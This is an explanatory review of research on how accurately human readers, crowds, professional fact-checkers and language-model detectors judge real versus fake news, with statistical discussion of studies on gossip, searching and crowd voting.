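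Word categories transferred a little better, at about 10 points above chance in both directions. In both datasets, real stories had more reasoning words, such as those expressing cause or insight, and fakes had more positive words. These differences may be a weak signal that doesn't depend on the subject or on who wrote the fakes.

The researchers also tested transfer inside the six-domain set, by training on five domains and testing on the sixth.

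| Domain left out of training | Readability | Word categories, with punctuation | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 90% | 62% | 80% |
| Education | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| Business | 53% | 76% | 85% |
| Sports | 51% | 73% | 81% |
| Politics | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| Entertainment | 61% | 70% | 75% |

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concluded that detectors transfer well to technology, education and politics and less well to sports, business and entertainment. This holds only for the readability features, with which the classifier correctly identified about 3 of the 40 real business stories. With all features, accuracy was highest for business and lowest for politics and entertainment, which tied. Each figure is based on 80 articles, so even the gap between 75% and 85% could be due to chance.

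With all features, accuracy averaged 80% across the six tests. That is higher than the 74% from ordinary cross-validation, even though in cross-validation the classifier had already seen articles from every domain. One likely reason is that the dataset pairs each real story with a fake version. If the real Nintendo story is in the training set and its fake version is in the test set, the fake shares many words with an article labelled real, which may lead the classifier to label it real too. Leaving out a whole domain avoids this by keeping each pair together.

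Moving to a new subject did not visibly lower the classifier's accuracy as long as the fakes came from the same kind of writer. It scored 75% on entertainment stories it had not trained on, but 51% on celebrity stories from the web. Entertainment and celebrity news are similar subjects, so most of the drop probably comes from how the researchers obtained the fakes. That could also explain most of the volunteers' difference of 7 to 9 points.

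More recent detectors also tend to do worse on gossip. *ZoFia* (2025) describes a system in which language models search for evidence, argue for and against a story, and reach a verdict. Its developers tested it on FakeNewsNet, a public collection of political stories (PolitiFact) and entertainment stories (GossipCop). They restricted searches to pages that predated the article and blocked the fact-checking sites that could have revealed the answer.

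| Detector | Political news | Entertainment news |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, prompted | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 74% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 77% | 64% |
| ZoFia with DeepSeek-v3 | 92% | 79% |

A different mix of real and fake articles in the two parts could explain some of the drop in accuracy. But ZoFia's average F1 score across real and fake news, which is less sensitive to the mix, also fell, from 88% to 61%. Its developers attribute this to gossip being subjective and ambiguous, which makes it hard to verify.

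### Real entertainment news that language models call fake

A detector can score low on gossip because it misses fakes or because it rejects real stories. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured the second error. The study took real articles from GossipCop and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to sort them by genre. Two people independently checked a sample of 400 articles, and their agreed labels matched the model's for 93%. The final set had 1,421 articles of entertainment gossip and 379 of hard news, meaning factual reports on subjects such as public affairs, crime and institutions. Four models then read the text of each article, without web access, and labelled it real or fake.

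| Model | False positive rate, entertainment | False positive rate, hard news |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 are far too large to be due to chance. The two models also tended to reject the same articles. They shared 135 false positives, compared with about 52 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

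All the articles come from one collection, which avoids the problem that undermines the 2017 comparison, where articles on different subjects also came from different collections. But it also means that the hard news is not typical. Lai's examples include new Oscars rules, the toxicology report on the musician Prince and an arrest warrant for an actress. These are sober stories about famous people, so the study compares two ways of covering celebrities more than it compares celebrity news with political news.

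Claude's and Gemini's low false positive rates could reflect an ability to tell real stories from fake ones or a tendency to call almost everything real. A detector that calls everything real has a false positive rate of zero, and Lai measured recall only for DeepSeek. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles and had a false positive rate of 17.5%, which would give an accuracy of about 67% on a balanced set. The two volunteers in 2017 scored 77% and 80% on a different sample of celebrity stories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Lai's tests, so the figures show how models performed in early 2026.

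Lai then tested whether style caused the errors. DeepSeek rewrote 50 real entertainment articles as hard news, and all four models judged both versions. DeepSeek called 5 of the originals and 5 of the rewrites fake, correcting three errors and making three new ones. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16. It corrected two and made seven new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude went from one error to two, and Gemini from none to one.

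The errors did not fall after the rewriting, as they should have if style alone explained them. But the rewriting also shortened the articles from an average of 231 words to 139 and kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations. A story with fewer names and details may look less credible, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the sober tone. Lai therefore rules out only a strong version of the style explanation.

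Changing the prompt had more effect, at least on DeepSeek. Lai told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge only the specific claims. Lai then ran both the original prompt and the new one on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake. With the original prompt, DeepSeek now called 94 of the 249 (38%) real, even though its randomness setting was zero. Of the 155 it still called fake, the expert prompt corrected 77, or about half. Recall on fake entertainment articles stayed about the same, at 53.9%.

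That instability weakens the result. If more than a third of the labels change when nothing else does, some of the 77 would probably have changed on another run with the old prompt. A third such run would have shown how many. The rerun also left out the 1,172 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had labelled correctly at first, so it could not show how many of them the new prompt would mislabel. The new prompt could well mislabel some, because in a small pilot with GPT-5.2 it corrected three errors and introduced seven.

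### Why gossip might be different

People do better on celebrity news than on serious news, while many detectors do worse. Four explanations for this pattern come up often, but none has strong evidence.

Familiarity is the most intuitive explanation. Many readers know who is married to whom in Hollywood, but few know what a games console will cost in March. No study here tested this directly, and the little indirect evidence there is goes against it. Shephard and colleagues' students lived and studied in Scotland, yet they could not tell real from fake items about Scotland or education. In Lai's study of language models, both groups of articles feature celebrities, so knowing the names can't easily explain why the models rejected more of one group.

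Claims about private life are difficult to check because arguments and reconciliations often leave no public record. Lai read the one-sentence reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 false positives, and in 35 cases the model treated the claim as suspicious partly or wholly on these grounds. However, Lai was the only coder and did not draw the sample at random, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its label. Searching can still help with gossip, since ZoFia's accuracy on entertainment news dropped from 79% to 71% when its developers switched off its searches. The lack of public records would make gossip harder for people too, so it can't explain the volunteers' advantage.

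The evidence on genre style is mixed. Gossip is emotional and dramatic even when it is true, so a detector that associates such language with fake news will reject real stories. The Michigan classifier's failure on celebrity news is compatible with a difference in style, but the classifier made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly every story as real. In Lai's rewriting test, a plainer style brought no benefit, though the reservations above apply.

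Distrust of the genre would lead a reader or a model to rate entertainment journalism as less credible, whatever the article says. Lai found signs of this in 27 of the 85 reasons, including six that also mentioned private life. The Twitter participants' lower ratings for entertainment suggest that people share this distrust. It would lead the 2017 volunteers to catch more fake celebrity stories but also to reject more real ones, so it would improve their accuracy on a balanced set only if they had otherwise been too trusting. The preprint gives only their overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether they recognised false gossip or just doubted gossip in general.

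## Experiments with large samples of readers

Most evidence about ordinary readers comes from one experimental design. Participants see a series of headlines, often laid out like Facebook posts, and rate the accuracy of each one. Some headlines are true, usually from mainstream outlets. The others are false, and a fact-checking site such as Snopes or PolitiFact has usually debunked them. Participants answer yes or no, or use a scale, for example from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

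These experiments include far more people and stories than the studies with two volunteers or 175 students. Their main weakness is that researchers choose the headlines, and that choice greatly affects the scores.

### What the pooled results amount to

The meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay covers 194,438 participants in 40 countries, about 88% of them in the United States or Europe. A typical participant rated 18 items. Because the studies used different rating scales, Pfänder and Altay converted every result into Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings:

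$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Discernment averaged 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22) and was positive in 298 of the 303 results. Skepticism bias averaged 0.32 (interval 0.24 to 0.39) and was positive in 203 of them.

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 or more large, but d doesn't directly measure how often people are right. A rough estimate assumes that the ratings of true and false items form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.12 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen true item would then get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.79 for a detector. A reader who labelled items as true when their ratings were above the midpoint between the two centres would be right about 71% of the time.

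The skepticism bias determines where these curves sit on the rating scale. A bias of 0.32 means that true and false items together average 0.16 standard deviations below the midpoint. True items then average 0.40 standard deviations above the midpoint and false ones 0.72 below it. If every rating above the midpoint counts as "real", people accept about 66% of true items and reject about 76% of false ones.

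Ratings on a four-point scale don't really form smooth curves, but the result is close to a direct count by Sultan and colleagues, who pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans and found that 67.9% were correct.

Sultan and colleagues' participants, however, showed no overall bias: they were right about 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. The answer format may explain some of the disagreement, since Sultan and colleagues analysed true-or-false verdicts. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the skepticism bias was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale but only 0.22 in studies with two possible answers. Some of the bias therefore seems to reflect how confident readers are in their judgments. A reader who rates a true story "somewhat accurate" and a false one "not at all accurate" has judged both correctly, but their ratings still produce a skepticism bias.

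An average could also come from a skilled minority while everyone else guesses. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings from 42,074 participants, and 79.9% of them had a positive discernment score. The other fifth may still have some ability, because a score from about 20 headlines is noisy. Someone who tossed a coin for ten true and ten false headlines would get a positive score 41% of the time. Someone who accepts 65% of true headlines and 35% of false ones in the long run would still fail to get a positive score 12% of the time.

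The results behind the average of 1.12 also vary widely. Sampling error accounts for only 0.03% of the variation in discernment. Almost all the rest comes from differences between samples, such as who took part, which headlines they saw and how they answered.

### Why false news is easier to spot than a lie

People do no better than chance at judging whether someone is lying to them, according to research that Pfänder and Altay cite. Most of the signs they look for in a speaker's words and behaviour have little to do with lying. Some of the signs people can use to judge news are informative. The outlets that people trust least do publish more false stories, and false stories tend to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true ones.

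People lean slightly towards doubt when they judge news, but they tend to believe what they hear in conversation, perhaps because most of it is true. Low trust in the media may be one reason for this doubt.

The comparison is flawed, though, because fact-checkers had already published verdicts on most of the false headlines, and some participants may have seen them. People judging a stranger's lies in a laboratory have no published verdicts to draw on. Pfänder and Altay say they cannot rule out that fact-checking explains part of people's skill.

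### Country, answer scale, pictures and politics

Discernment averaged 0.99 and was 0.23 higher in American samples than elsewhere. In every country, though, people rated true news as more accurate than false news.

The answer scale made a bigger difference. Discernment was 1.28 in studies with a four-point scale and 0.91 in those with two possible answers. About half of this gap could come from how answers are recorded rather than from readers' ability, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record differences of degree. Under the bell-curve model, splitting ratings with a d of 1.28 into "yes" and "no" at the midpoint lowers d to 1.09.

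Pictures made readers more skeptical without changing their discernment. The skepticism bias was 0.23 for plain headlines, 0.45 with a picture and 0.56 with a picture and opening lines. Pfänder and Altay suspect that the social media format makes people warier.

These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. The evidence on politics is better because the same participants rated headlines that suited their own side and headlines that suited the other. Across 31 samples, political agreement had no clear effect on discernment (a difference of 0.08, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17). It had a large effect on bias, which was −0.20 for headlines that suited the participant's side and 0.58 for headlines that suited the other. On the bell-curve model, with discernment fixed at 1.12, these bias figures translate as follows.

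| Headline | True items accepted | False items accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the reader's side | 75% | 32% | 71% |
| Suits the other side | 61% | 20% | 70% |

Partisanship affects which mistakes people make much more than how many they make. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of news they dislike but not gullible about news they like. The second conclusion is borderline because the interval for agreeable headlines (−0.42 to 0.01) barely includes zero.

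### Does reading the whole article help?

Volunteers in Ruffo's FakeNewsLab did no better when they saw more than a headline. In June 2020, these Italian speakers judged the same 20 stories, ten true and ten false, on a mock news site. The site randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five versions.

| What volunteers saw | Average correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Headline and short excerpt | 14.79 |
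| Headline and full article | 14.51 |
| Headline, excerpt and other volunteers' real ratings | 15.31 |
| Headline, excerpt and random numbers presented as ratings | 14.43 |

In the fifth version, which named the source, scores did not differ significantly from those with the headline and excerpt alone.

Showing volunteers the full article lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Many of them probably didn't read it, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of offering people an article than of the effect of reading one. From the seventh story onwards, those with the full text answered faster than everyone else, and only 70% of them finished the test, compared with 82% of those who saw excerpts.

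Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*. Each of their American respondents judged only three articles, all less than 48 hours old. Access to the full text made them 8.9 percentage points more likely to agree with professional fact-checkers when the source was hidden, and 5.9 points more likely when it was visible.

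Fatigue is one likely reason for the difference between the experiments. But better judgment may not account for the whole gain. *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, a related working paper by the same team, reports that people also seemed to believe false articles more often when they saw the full text. Its main sample had 102 true articles and 37 false ones. With that mix, anything that makes readers more willing to believe articles will raise their accuracy.

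Pfänder and Altay also found no significant difference between studies that showed an article's source and studies that didn't. In FakeNewsLab, seeing the source strongly affected how volunteers judged individual stories, but the effects cancelled out. Volunteers more often believed a true crime story when they saw it came from *Il Messaggero*, a major newspaper, but more often rejected true stories when they saw the stories came from clickbait sites. The American respondents benefited more, perhaps because those who got the full article with its source saw it on the publisher's own website. Seeing the source made them 7 points less likely to believe articles from low-quality sites and about 4 points more likely to believe mainstream ones.

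### Which readers do better

Sultan and colleagues used their individual data to separate ability from bias for each kind of reader. In their model, average ability is 1.19, and the figures below are added to or subtracted from it. A positive bias means readers lean towards answering "true".

| Factor | Ability | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
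| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| More education | no clear effect | +0.10 |
| Female rather than male | no clear effect | −0.07 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | no clear effect | +0.29 |

Older people are better at judging headlines, although earlier research found that they share more misinformation. Education made people more trusting without clearly making them better judges. Participants were more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before.

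The working paper by Aslett and colleagues reports some of these effects as changes in the chance of believing a false article, which was 34% for the average respondent. The chance was 22 percentage points higher for people who had heard the story before, 16 points higher for those who shared the article's political slant, and 3 points lower with every ten extra years of age. The familiarity figure is hard to interpret, since people may think they have heard a story before just because it sounds plausible.

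The party gap could arise because researchers happened to pick false headlines that appeal to Republicans. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, drew 80 items at random from a large collection of articles from Google News and three fact-checking sites and showed them to 1,393 Americans. Conservatives were still worse than liberals at telling true items from false ones, but they were less swayed by whether an item matched their politics.

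Part of the gap may reflect motivation more than ability. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) found that motivating people to be accurate closed a substantial part of the gap. People improved only at judging true headlines.

### Where the headlines come from

Pfänder and Altay's results depend on false stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Three of their 67 papers instead took headlines from news sites as they were published, and researchers or fact-checkers judged them soon afterward. The three are Allen, Arechar and colleagues' *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Aslett and colleagues' *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), and a 2021 study by Garrett and Bond. Among their 10,170 American participants, discernment was below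 average and the bias reversed, with readers believing false stories more than they doubted true ones.

In a working paper by Aslett and colleagues, an algorithm picked the most popular article from each of five groups of news sites, three of them low-quality, on each of 31 days between November 2019 and February 2020. Six professional fact-checkers assessed the articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer. Respondents could choose "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine".

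Readers called false articles true 33.2% of the time and false 32.9% of the time. They called true articles true 62.0% of the time and false 14.6% of the time. Offering an extra dollar for each correct answer didn't help, and made them 3 percentage points more likely to believe false articles.

Among definite answers, respondents rejected 50% of the false articles and 19% of the true ones. Had they been guessing, they would have rejected about half of the true ones too. These rates give an accuracy of 65% on a balanced set and a d′ of 0.87, not far below the 0.93 implied by Sultan and colleagues' percentages. The two results differ more in response bias, with a c of +0.44 here, a strong lean towards belief. Leaving out the undecided answers probably overstates respondents' ability, since they may have been undecided about the hardest articles.

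The paper also reports that about 90% of people who judged four or more false articles believed at least one. That share is high partly because each person had several chances to be fooled. If each false article has a one-in-three chance of fooling a reader, about 80% of readers will believe at least one out of four.

Fresh stories are probably harder to judge than those taken from fact-checking sites because the sites favour claims they can clearly refute. The sites also prefer widely believed stories, which should make their selections harder, but the popular articles in the working paper included misleading ones that even the professionals didn't always agree on. Many of those would not count as fake news if the term requires a fabricated central claim. The initial lack of debunkings doesn't explain the difference, because belief was, if anything, higher when the team showed the same articles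 to other people three to six months later.

Results also depend on which true stories readers see. FakeNewsLab volunteers called 60% of the stories false, which means they caught about 84% of the false ones but accepted only about 64% of the true ones. Ruffo had deliberately picked little-known true stories, some of them badly written clickbait, so the volunteers' skepticism was partly a response to how dubious these stories looked.

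### Sixty percent in Copenhagen

*Fake News and True News Assessment* (2025), by Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues, reports a study in which about 1,300 people judged short news stories and were right roughly 60% of the time, according to Copenhagen Business School's summary, *We are poor at spotting fake news*. The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, according to a summary by Baiyere.

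The researchers tested whether evidence helps people more than a warning label does. They showed participants a fact-checker's explanation of each claim with the verdict removed. Accuracy rose to 66%, and people changed their minds about as readily when the evidence went against their politics as when it didn't. Showing the top results of a Google search did not raise accuracy overall. Weak evidence of this kind tended to make people either more or less willing to believe claims in general, so they improved on true claims and got worse on false ones, or the reverse.

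Participants who first did a short word task about truth and lies, such as finding the opposite of "genuine", made better use of the evidence. Their accuracy rose by about four points, and raw search results then helped them almost as much as the fact-checkers' explanations.

A third of the answers were still wrong even when people had a fact-checker's explanation in front of them. Some participants may not have read it carefully, or the claims may have been unusually difficult. If every claim came with such an explanation, even the true ones had presumably looked doubtful enough to check. In most other experiments, the true items are ordinary stories from mainstream outlets. That could explain much of the difference between 60% here and 68% in Sultan and colleagues' data.

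### When a test has only six stories

A large number of participants cannot make up for a small number of stories. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* (October 2026) tested whether people with safer online habits judge news better. The 306 participants in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who were 23 years old on average, judged four true stories and two false ones. The researchers found no consistent relationship.

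With two false stories, a participant's recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and someone who guesses will catch both a quarter of the time. For a person whose long-run accuracy is 70%, the standard error of a score based on six stories is 19 percentage points. With 20 stories it is 10 points, and with 80 it is 5.

Such noisy scores can hide a real relationship. Suppose people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and has a correlation of 0.20 with their knowledge of online security. On a six-story test, the expected correlation would shrink to about 0.09. The study would probably miss it, because with 306 participants a correlation must reach about 0.11 to be significant.

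The researchers found significant links between some knowledge questions and some stories, but rightly gave these links little weight. Twelve questions and six stories make 72 pairs, so chance alone should produce three or four significant ones.

More participants would help with that problem but would not reduce the error from the choice of stories. If the difficulty of stories varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average recall on two false stories has a standard error of 14 points, however many people take the test. With the 40 false headlines in Hubeny and colleagues' study, the standard error would be about 3 points.

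### Good at it, or barely better than chance?

Copenhagen Business School describes people as "simply not very good" at judging news, while Pfänder and Altay write that people "appear to be quite good" at it. Both descriptions are fair, partly because they use different standards. The last column below shows how far each group got from random guessing (50%) towards a perfect score.

| Readers | Accuracy | Distance covered from guessing to perfect |
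|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsLab, headline and excerpt | 74% | 48% |
| Pfänder and Altay, converted from d | 71% | 42% |
| Sultan and colleagues | 68% | 36% |
| Aslett and colleagues' working paper, definite answers only | 65% | 31% |
| Copenhagen study, without help | 60% | 20% |

A d of 1.12 is large compared with most effects psychologists measure, yet readers with that level of discernment still get about three items in ten wrong. Accuracy of 60% is only 10 points above guessing, but luck can't explain the difference. Even if each of the 1,300 participants had judged just one claim, 60% would be seven standard errors above 50%.

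The choice of stories probably explains much of the spread in the table, although the participants and answer options also differed. A detector that scored 70% on both the FakeNewsLab stories and the Copenhagen claims would be less accurate than people on the first set and clearly more accurate than them on the second.

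## Crowds, professional fact-checkers and readers who can search

Most readers in these experiments worked alone and relied on what they already knew, so their scores are a weak human baseline. Outside an experiment, several readers can pool their judgments, a professional can spend half an hour on one story, and anyone can search online. Pooling and expertise usually raise the score that a detector has to beat, but the effect of searching is less predictable.

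### What voting adds

Suppose each reader labels 70% of stories correctly and readers' mistakes are unrelated. If three readers vote, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of voters $n$ with individual accuracy $p$, the majority's accuracy is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

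Real crowds gain less than this because some stories fool most people. Suppose 80 of 100 stories are ordinary and 20 are deceptive. If each reader has an 85% chance of being right about an ordinary story but only a 10% chance with a deceptive one, average accuracy is still 70%.

| Voters | All stories equally hard | 20 deceptive stories in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
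| 25 | 98% | 80% |

With the deceptive stories included, no crowd of any size can do better than 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on those 20 stories, since a single reader is right 10% of the time and a majority of five is right less than 1% of the time. The value of a crowd therefore depends on how many stories fool more than half of its members.

### Crowds against professionals

Two American studies from 2021 compared crowds with professional fact-checkers and reached different conclusions. The one favourable to crowds is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. The researchers sampled 207 articles from a set supplied by Facebook, which included articles that were going viral, covered civic or health topics, or had been flagged as suspicious by its internal models. They paid 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 20 articles each from the headline and opening sentence alone, and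 the workers spent about 36 seconds on each article. Three freelance fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles for up to 30 minutes each.

The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When workers were told who had published the article, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. The researchers concluded that a small crowd can match fact-checkers, and estimated that a ten-person crowd would cost about $0.90 per article.

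That comparison flatters the crowd a little. The researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but the 0.62 comes from comparing fact-checkers one to one, and an average is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the fact-checkers' ratings correlate at $r = 0.62$, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality should correlate with the average of the other three at about

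$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}} = \frac{0.62}{0.864} \approx 0.72$$

By this standard, 22 workers did slightly worse than one additional professional fact-checker, which is still a strong result for people who had read only two sentences.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found less encouraging results. The team collected 12,883 judgments of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites, all within 72 hours of publication. About 90 Americans judged each article, and the team treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as correct. According to the team's own article in Tech Policy Press, *A Modest Ox* (2021), crowds that simply voted were correct less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

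Machine-learning models that weighed the crowd's answers did better than simple voting. The best reached 68%, against a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the same articles. The team concluded that no approach matched a single fact-checker, but the standard error on 135 articles is about 4 points, so a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. The shortfall of almost 10 points for simple voting is less likely to be due to chance.

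The team suggests three reasons for the different results. Its articles all came from low-quality publishers, whereas Facebook's set included mainstream ones. Its articles were also new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old and the facts were already established. Finally, its respondents saw the full article instead of just the headline and opening. This last difference probably helped its respondents rather than hurt them, because Aslett and colleagues found that readers were more accurate when they saw the full text.

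The method of pooling may also matter. Averaged ratings preserve weak doubts that votes discard, so an article can stand out as suspicious even if most people would vote "true". In the working paper by Aslett's team, which used similar fresh articles, readers called false articles true about as often as they called them false. Adding voters doesn't help when opinion on a story is that evenly split.

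Both studies also assigned articles to people, but volunteers on a real platform can skip the difficult ones. On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, and a note becomes public only if raters with differing political views find it helpful. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) asked 382 Americans how hard it would be to check the claims in 2,250 vaccine posts for which someone had proposed a note. Posts rated easiest had a 9.3% chance of getting a public note, compared with 5.0% for the hardest. Volunteers wrote just as many notes for hard claims, but fewer people rated those notes.

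The difficulty ratings were very noisy because only two people rated each post and they barely agreed. But this kind of noise would normally hide a relationship rather than create one. Claims that were both hard to check and plausible got a public note only 4.6% of the time. A volunteer crowd could therefore label posts accurately and still miss most of the falsehoods that people are likely to believe.

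### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other, even though studies treat their ratings as the correct answers. In the Facebook study, all three fact-checkers chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of articles, and two of the three did for another 42.0%. Two fact-checkers picked at random would therefore agree on 49.3 + 42.0/3, or about 63%, of articles. The kappa was 0.38. The researchers discussed some of the disagreements with the fact-checkers and found that they came from reasoned differences of opinion, not carelessness. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated less on political articles (0.56 on average) than on the rest (0.69).

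Recent studies have found similar disagreement. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates news reporting by AI systems, experts verifying individual claims had an agreement of 0.39 on the test set, measured on a chance-corrected scale like kappa. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) gave five medical experts the same research abstracts for each of five claims, and their verdicts still did not converge. Five claims are too few to measure agreement precisely, but the study shows that giving experts the same evidence isn't enough to remove disagreement.

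Published fact-checks look much more consistent. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. According to *FACTors* (2025), the verdicts differed on 228 claims (30%), but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for the sites' different rating scales. Agreement was lower in an older comparison that *FACTors* cites, where PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gave matching verdicts on 49 of 77 shared claims.

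Snopes and PolitiFact probably agree almost perfectly partly because fact-checking sites choose claims they can settle. *Fact-check?* (2026) lists checkability and available evidence among the conditions for taking on a claim. It also reports that only 8% of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations received a "true" verdict. Labels from these sites are probably reliable, but a detector that labelled every claim in such a collection "not true" would be right about 92% of the time.

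Where fact-checkers do disagree, even a perfect detector can't get a perfect score. Suppose two fact-checkers label stories true or false, each is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on a share $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ of stories. If they agree on 75%, each must be right about 85% of the time. A detector with real accuracy $a$, scored against one of them, will appear to have an accuracy of

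$$s = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

If a fact-checker's labels are right 85% of the time, a flawless detector would score 85% against them. A detector that is actually 90% accurate would score 78%, and a reader who is actually 80% accurate would score 71%, so a true lead of 10 points would look like 7. Pooling also helps here, since the majority verdict of three such fact-checkers would be right about 94% of the time. If fact-checkers share mistakes, however, their labels are less accurate than their agreement suggests.

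*NewsBench* provides direct evidence of this problem. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous, but scoring against the experts' original labels would have counted the AI judge as wrong every time. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

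### What searching does to individual readers

Guides to spotting fake news often tell readers to look a story up. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in *Nature* in December 2023, tested that advice in five experiments with thousands of Americans. The first and last experiments compared people who searched with people who did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of people who called an article true. The last column shows the change in discernment, which is the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones.

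| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Searches recorded, separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more willing to believe false articles in every experiment. It usually made them more willing to believe true ones too, though the effects on true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. Searching therefore consistently shifted people's bias towards belief. Discernment rose slightly when separate groups judged the articles and fell when the same people judged them twice, so it isn't clear that searching made people better or worse at telling true from false.

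In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed it to "false". Some would probably have changed their answers just from being asked twice, but that wouldn't easily explain why so many more switched to "true". Aslett and colleagues also report that searching didn't change how often people called false articles false, even though more people called them true. The net increase in "true" answers must therefore have come from people who had been undecided.

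The researchers' explanation is that a search for a false story often leads to a "data void", where few reliable sources have covered the subject and unreliable sites fill the results. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google search results. Among people checking false articles, 38% got at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking true articles.

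The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned an unreliable site. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. More generally, 77% of searches in which people pasted a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

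Searchers were more likely than the comparison group to believe false articles if at least 10% of their links came from unreliable news sites, which could be one link in ten. Searchers who saw only very reliable sites were not more likely to believe them. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who search badly may also judge what they find differently.

The experiments used few false articles, 13 in the first and 17 in the fifth. The fact-checkers who labelled them agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). When the researchers kept only the articles that would still be labelled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer significant in two of four studies. The data date from 2019 to 2021, and search results may have changed since.

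Searching can also reduce belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average credibility rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Pandemic claims had attracted many corrections by then, which may have made reliable results easier to find. But participants rated only misleading videos, so the drop could reflect either better judgment or greater doubt in general.

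### Crowds that search

Searching for evidence seems to help more when researchers pool the searchers' judgments. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowd workers used a customised search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians. Their judgments separated true statements from false ones well once the researchers merged neighbouring grades on the truth scale, although workers' backgrounds affected their accuracy.

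*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) tested the effect of evidence more directly, using 374 articles from both 2021 crowd studies. Some workers only read the article, some also searched for evidence, and others reviewed links that the searchers had found. The searchers came closest to journalists' judgments. A panel of about 15 searchers agreed with another journalist as much as a panel of three journalists did. Facebook helped fund the research.

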